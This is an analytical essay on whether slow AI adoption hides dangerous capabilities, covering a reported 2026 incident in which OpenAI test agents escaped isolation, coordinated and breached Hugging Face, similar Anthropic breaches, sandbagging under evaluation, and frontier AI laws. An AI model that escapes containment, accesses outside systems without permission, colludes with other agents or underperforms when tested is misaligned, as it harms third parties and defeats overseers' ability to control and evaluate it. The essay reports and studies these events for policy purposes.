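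The agents were supposed to work separately, cut off from the internet, on problems that tested their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. The agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages and searched other companies' systems for answers, but the break-in didn't raise their scores. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the problems the agents discussed in their messages, 93 percent were among those 198.

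At OpenAI's request, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how its agents hacked Hugging Face. Their analysis covers only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack.

The agents did real but limited damage. OpenAI says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained "limited private data". According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, one database and some internal credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to its users.

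Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She is concerned that future groups of agents could hide their tracks better. The damage at Hugging Face shows that a model can harm an outside company before the model has any customers, though it doesn't establish how far such agents could get.

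Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, where it found three cases of its models gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' data. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which went back to April. The internal model had no outside users. Opus 4.7 came from a line that Anthropic sells to the public, but customers played no part in any of the three breaches.

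By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and Meta had disclosed one of its own, so the problem extended beyond one company. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behavior that month. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two earlier incidents that became known later, a May incident involving the code repository RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

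Fowler compares the breaches to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison fits the question of adoption because a laboratory virus can be dangerous even if few people work with it.

### A model that Anthropic held back

Claude Mythos Preview had a dangerous capability that only a few people could use. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, according to IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview could complete the institute's simulated attack on a computer network. At the time, Anthropic had given access only to selected organizations, under a program called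 Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

The model had so few users that an adoption survey would have recorded almost nothing. The simulated attack is evidence of what one user could attempt, though a real company might be harder to attack if its security staff were watching.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber relays a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had reached the model through a contractor, despite the restrictions on access. As a reason to doubt the more dramatic claims, the newsletter also cites the security firm VulnCheck, which searched the public catalog of software flaws and could tie only one directly to Project Glasswing. But VulnCheck searched soon after the launch, and companies usually fix a flaw before they publish it, so the low count may reflect timing more than the model's abilities.

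CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that hostile governments could already break into critical infrastructure, and that it isn't clear how much worse tools like Mythos will make things. In peacetime, governments also hold back from the most damaging attacks because they fear escalation. This argument is strong for governments but weaker for criminals, who have less reason to fear a war, and it doesn't apply to AI agents that attack without anyone telling them to.

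Any protection the restriction gave was temporary. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. Once an open-weight model can do what Mythos Preview did, no company can vet the people who use it.

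### Narayanan and Kapoor on deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks are realized "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They see a long chain of events between a new capability and its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. On this view, governments and companies should worry less about how fast models improve and more about how people use them.

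*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight Institute, points out that attackers can cause harm without waiting for a whole organization to adopt AI. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts its economic forecast but is more worried about AI's risks. Its optimism about misuse depends on defenders having good tools and on society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, not on slow adoption. The essay acknowledges that a reader can consistently accept its forecast for jobs and reject its view of safety.

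For models that act on their own, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on control. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Control* means preventing harm even if alignment fails, for example by limiting what the system can access. In 2025, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

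The breaches of 2026 bear directly on both claims, but whether they refute the one about deployment depends on what "deployment" means. If it means release to customers, the Hugging Face breach refutes the claim, because the main model had no customers. If it means running a model anywhere it can affect real systems, the claim still stands, but a test inside a laboratory then counts as deployment, and the public's slow adoption of AI is no reassurance.

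The chain of events was also much shorter than the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. On July 8 the agents regained access to the internet after OpenAI had rebuilt a compromised system, and by July 11 they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. No customer, insurer or regulator was in a position to prevent the harm. Only OpenAI could have stopped the test, and it had missed earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

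Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which argues that OpenAI didn't take adequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the breach. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She blames OpenAI for neglecting very basic engineering practices and says talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility.

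But Narayanan and Kapoor no longer describe control as fairly easy. They write that it isn't a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new methods, usable tools and changes inside companies. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They remain "cautiously optimistic" and devote a third of the essay to how their views on safety have changed.

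If a known precaution would have stopped the July breach, the breach is weak evidence that nobody can control today's agents, but stronger evidence that companies won't always take the precautions they know about, especially when competing to release models. This weakens an argument that relies on people having many chances to intervene.

### Do defenders adopt AI too?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence about hacking comes from *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. But they became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company has better access to its own software than an attacker does. Just Security makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, noting that defenders can use AI to find and patch flaws almost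 as readily as attackers can use it to hack.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions did not go smoothly. When computer worms were new, teenagers could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI, and they call governments' efforts to protect them underwhelming.

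The same obstacles that delay AI's economic effects can also delay defense. A criminal can try a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, test the software and schedule repairs to systems that doctors are using. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automation, and cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. For example, if attackers gained a new hacking ability seven months after the leading laboratory did, and a hospital installed defenses two years after the laboratory gained it, the hospital would be exposed for 17 months. Taking three years to install them would lengthen the exposure to 29 months.

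Hugging Face wasn't a slow organization, but it struggled to get help from AI during the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that it couldn't use the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The US government had required the American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them, while OpenAI's own agents were running with reduced safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this as support for their view that restrictions on AI have downsides and don't fully work, since the limits hindered a legitimate defender. But the case also shows that defenders don't always get a capability at the same time as attackers.

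Nobody can yet say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer. A software company that can update its product overnight may well become safer, while a school with old computers and no security staff probably won't, at least for a few years.

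### Practical obstacles and a laboratory trial

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an attacker needs more than knowledge. Someone planning a biological attack would have to get materials, use specialized equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make those steps harder without restricting AI, for instance by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

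The best evidence on practical skills comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some answers.

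Four of the participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five of those without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 27 percent of novices to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it, so they greatly overestimated both the success rate and the benefit of AI.

The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some people in the AI group also made little use of what the models could do. For example, 40 percent never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

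The trial leaves open whether AI made a difference. So few people finished the core sequence that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62 times, which would make it a substantial help.

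The models are also out of date. Most of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, were available when the trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools might help more.

On the other hand, the trial was easier than real life in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. A novice working in secret would have to obtain the equipment and materials and carry out the whole project.

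The trial also compared groups of novices and excluded trained biologists. A small average gain for novices doesn't rule out a large gain for a trained biologist who knows which questions to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. The trial is therefore better evidence about how many new attackers AI might create than about how much it could help the most skilled ones.

The 2026 breaches don't weaken this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because they all took place on computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could try thousands of things in five days without buying equipment, handling samples or waiting for cells to grow. Practical obstacles are therefore a much better reason for optimism about biological weapons than about hacking, although the direct evidence on biology comes from models that are now more than a year old.

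## Does slow adoption make dangerous capabilities harder to notice?

Developers, outside evaluators, governments and the public can each miss a dangerous capability for different reasons. Slow adoption limits the public's knowledge most, because people learn about AI mainly by using it or hearing how it has affected others. Developers are the least affected, since they can test a model that has no customers.

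| Who might notice | What they mainly rely on | What changes when few people use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests before release, its own staff's use, records of customers' sessions | Fewer customer sessions to learn from |
| Outside evaluators | Tests, once they have access | Little |
| Government | Developers' reports, incident reports, its own tests | Fewer incidents to learn from |
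| Public | Personal experience, news, economic statistics | Very little to see |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that developers know what safety problems arose in training and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. It also reports that the best models inside the leading companies are more capable than the ones on sale, and that incident reporting is so limited that outsiders can't easily tell whether companies' precautions work. METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon chart, publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

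### More time to test, fewer people looking

Slow adoption gives developers and evaluators time to test a model before much depends on it. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. If firms take a year to adopt that model, the result is available before most of them decide whether to use it. But slow adoption also means fewer people try unusual things with the model, and rare problems appear only after many attempts.

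The difference in scale is enormous. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. As with finding an attacker among a model's users, a behavior with probability *p* of appearing in any one session appears at least once in *n* sessions with probability

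1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to a behavior that appears once in a million sessions. The last column assumes that people recognize and report one occurrence in ten.

| Sessions | Chance that it appears | Chance that someone reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a large test) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 63% |

A test that finds nothing can still miss a rare behavior. If testers don't see the behavior in 10,000 sessions, they can be 95 percent confident only that it appears in fewer than about 3 sessions in 10,000. At that rate, it would still appear in about 3,000 of ten million sessions.

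Suppose a harmful behavior appears once per million sessions, and users report one occurrence in ten. The first report then takes ten million sessions on average. A popular model with ten million sessions a day gets there in one day, while a slowly adopted model with 10,000 a day takes nearly three years. Either way, the behavior will have appeared about ten times by then. So if the harm occurs at a fixed rate per session, slow adoption delays its discovery but doesn't increase the damage done before it is discovered.

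This reassurance doesn't apply to harm from people who deliberately look for a dangerous ability. An attacker can try thousands of variations on one request, and when a model has fewer ordinary users, it is less likely that one of them will find the problem first and report it. Developers also replace their models often, and a successor might well behave the same way. If the slowly adopted model stayed on sale for four months, people would use it for 1.2 million sessions, and the chance that anyone reported the behavior would be only 11 percent.

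Developers can get more people to probe a model without gaining more customers. Several run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. A developer's own staff can also supply a great many sessions, as at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that sessions are independent and that the behavior is equally likely in tests and in ordinary use. The last column of the table also assumes that someone will recognize the behavior and report it.

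Test sessions often resemble one another. If only certain questions trigger the behavior, asking 100 questions 100 times each is closer to running 100 sessions than 10,000, and the chance of finding a one-in-a-million trigger falls to about 0.01 percent. Users may also not recognize the behavior when it occurs. Someone who receives subtly unsafe code, for example, may never find out. An attacker who discovers a useful ability has reason to keep it secret, and developers have no record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

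The second assumption fails if a model behaves differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a model recognizes 99 tests in 100 and behaves well whenever it does, only 100 of 10,000 tests can reveal bad behavior. If it recognizes every test, no number of tests will reveal it.

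Ordinary use is then the main place the behavior could appear, so slow adoption hinders detection most in this case. Testers can try to make their tests look like ordinary use, but they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded.

### Predicting rare behavior from a small test

Testers usually ask a model a question once and record whether it gives a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by estimating the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given question draws out a harmful answer. A question that a model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in many thousands of attempts.

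Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities grow predictably as the number of questions rises. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions works once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will work about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

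The method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it. The chance of at least one harmful answer when people ask *n* questions once each is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

which reduces to the earlier formula if every question is equally risky.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about dangerous chemicals and another 100,000 about dangerous biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest question were that close 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look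 safer than it is.

Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for such rare events but leaves a lot of room for a bad decision. The method also assumes that test questions resemble later ones, and the attackers in these experiments didn't adapt to the model's answers. It doesn't help with a model that recognizes tests, because the probabilities measured during testing would be misleadingly low. The forecasts covered up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, which matches the gap between 10,000 test sessions and ten million user sessions.

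### Abilities that come out after release

The same experiments give a measured example of how a model can reveal more after release than it did at first. Jones and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in 2024. Nobody had to improve these models to get more harmful information out of them, because some questions that seemed to fail had a small chance of working, and repeating them enough times would eventually produce an answer.

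This result is mostly about how well a model's refusals hold. People can also bring out abilities that a model isn't refusing to show, by giving it better tools, more time or further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of recent progress comes from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computation before it answers. A test at release therefore measures what the model can do with the methods available at the time.

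METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. It then runs the main test within limits on time and the amount of text. If someone finds a better scaffold six months later, the same model could score higher.

The clearest evidence would come from testing the same model at release and again later with better tools. The Remote Labor Index doesn't isolate the effect of better tools, because its testers gave the agents more time and more software while newer models were replacing old ones.

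Slow adoption probably delays the discovery of dangerous capabilities, since customers and software companies build many of the tools that reveal them. A small group with a strong motive could still discover them early.

### Where the tests run out

METR warns on its chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". It added the warning in May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, then finding the length at which that chance is 50 percent. For a very capable model, the suite has few or no tasks near that length.

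METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a skilled person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. Even if all 31 were equally hard and a model could solve half of such tasks, chance would typically move its measured success rate by about 9 percentage points in either direction. METR runs each task six times, but this reduces the error only a little, because a model often gets the same result on a task every time. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third on every run and failed another third on every run.

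The human times are uncertain too, so some published horizons may be too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this uncertainty could lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, with a plausible range from no change to a 60 percent cut. A 16-hour horizon would become roughly 11 hours, or anywhere between 6 and 16.

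The suite's upper limit matters more for detecting danger than this possible overestimate. If two models both solve nearly all of the longest tasks, the test can't show whether one is far more capable. METR also doesn't have enough staff time to test every important model. In early September 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon, although Opus 4.7 was one of the models that broke out of Anthropic's tests.

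Longer tasks would not fix every problem with testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. Many tests don't measure what they are meant to. For example, a model can sometimes use shortcuts to answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject. Some dangerous skills are also hard to test safely, because a full test would involve having the model do part of the work of developing a weapon.

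Good benchmark scores may not carry over to real users. In one medical setting, models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers also can't foresee every way people will use a model. For example, researchers have got around a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

More use would help with the last two problems because it supplies real interactions and unexpected requests. It would do much less to reveal skills that few users have any reason to try, such as taking over a power station. Tests by specialists are still the best way to find those skills.

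### Reading weak productivity as weak capability

Slow adoption could also make dangerous capabilities harder to notice because officials or voters who see flat productivity may conclude that the models are weak and see little reason to pay for testing. That would be a poor inference, since flat productivity is almost as likely with very capable models as with weak ones. Less testing would then turn up fewer alarming results, which could seem to confirm that the models were weak.

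Stock market investors made a similar mistake with the 2025 report on failed company pilots. The idea that officials and voters do the same remains a hypothesis, and recent American legislation counts against it. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025, when AI had no clear effect on national productivity. The findings at the start of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to advances in model capabilities and to the risks of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

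Lawmakers rejected or softened some stricter proposals. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that the governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024. New York later cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which brought the act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither the veto nor the lower penalty shows that lawmakers considered productivity figures.

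Other people worry that alarm about future capabilities distracts from harm AI systems already do. Widely used systems tend to do a little harm to many people, and capability tests are bad at detecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

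AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. If that share were 1 percent of 20 million users, it would be 200,000 people. Their loneliness wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, which requires a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

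Some evidence suggests that attention is uneven. Companies' safety frameworks emphasize unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent less than weapons and hacking. The international report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from its 2026 edition, though it did this to complement other assessments that cover wider concerns. None of this proves that concern about dangerous capabilities caused the neglect. Better records of what happens when people use AI would help with both kinds of harm.

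### What brings a model under the law

A law can lead to early detection of a dangerous capability only if the duties it imposes begin before many people use the model. Duties under the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act begin with several triggers, some of which depend on commercial success.

| Trigger or condition | Where it applies | Does it work before wide adoption? |
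|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | EU, California, New York | Yes |
| Internal use by the developer | California, New York | Yes, for large developers |
| Release to customers | EU, California, New York | Yes, but internal use may come first |
| Serious incident | EU, California, New York | Only if something has already gone wrong |
| Number of users | EU | No |
| Developer's revenue | California, New York | No |

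In the EU, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (EY, 2025). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will be met, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*. A company usually knows how large a training run will be before it ends, so the notice can come well before release. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that include their abilities and number of users.

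But the definition in the EU AI Act's *Article 51* leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, the Act wouldn't cover the main model in the July breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Once a model is covered, its developer's duties include assessing risks from its development as well as from its sale or use, according to the copy of the law in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

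California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a report on a new model by the time they give customers access. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This duty is the best suited to catching a danger before anyone outside the company adopts the model, although three months is much longer than the few days that OpenAI's agents needed.

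New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, after an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It has the same threshold for computing power and nearly the same duty to report on internal use. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a model above that threshold in the state. The statement gives the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not the model's abilities.

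Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's law and within 72 hours under New York's. Both states define these incidents narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophic damage. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and that clause excludes behavior in tests designed to elicit such deception. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymized summaries. Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, but other laboratories might not hear about an incident reported under these laws in time to do the same.

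Thresholds based on the computing power used in training can miss dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when people use it. This adds nothing to the training total. A small but well-designed model could also be dangerous while staying under the limit.

The revenue condition links slow adoption to weak oversight more directly. Both states require reports on internal use only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, so if California's law had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been exempt for the whole year, although it was already one of the leading developers. New York originally used computing power to decide which developers counted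 as large, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.
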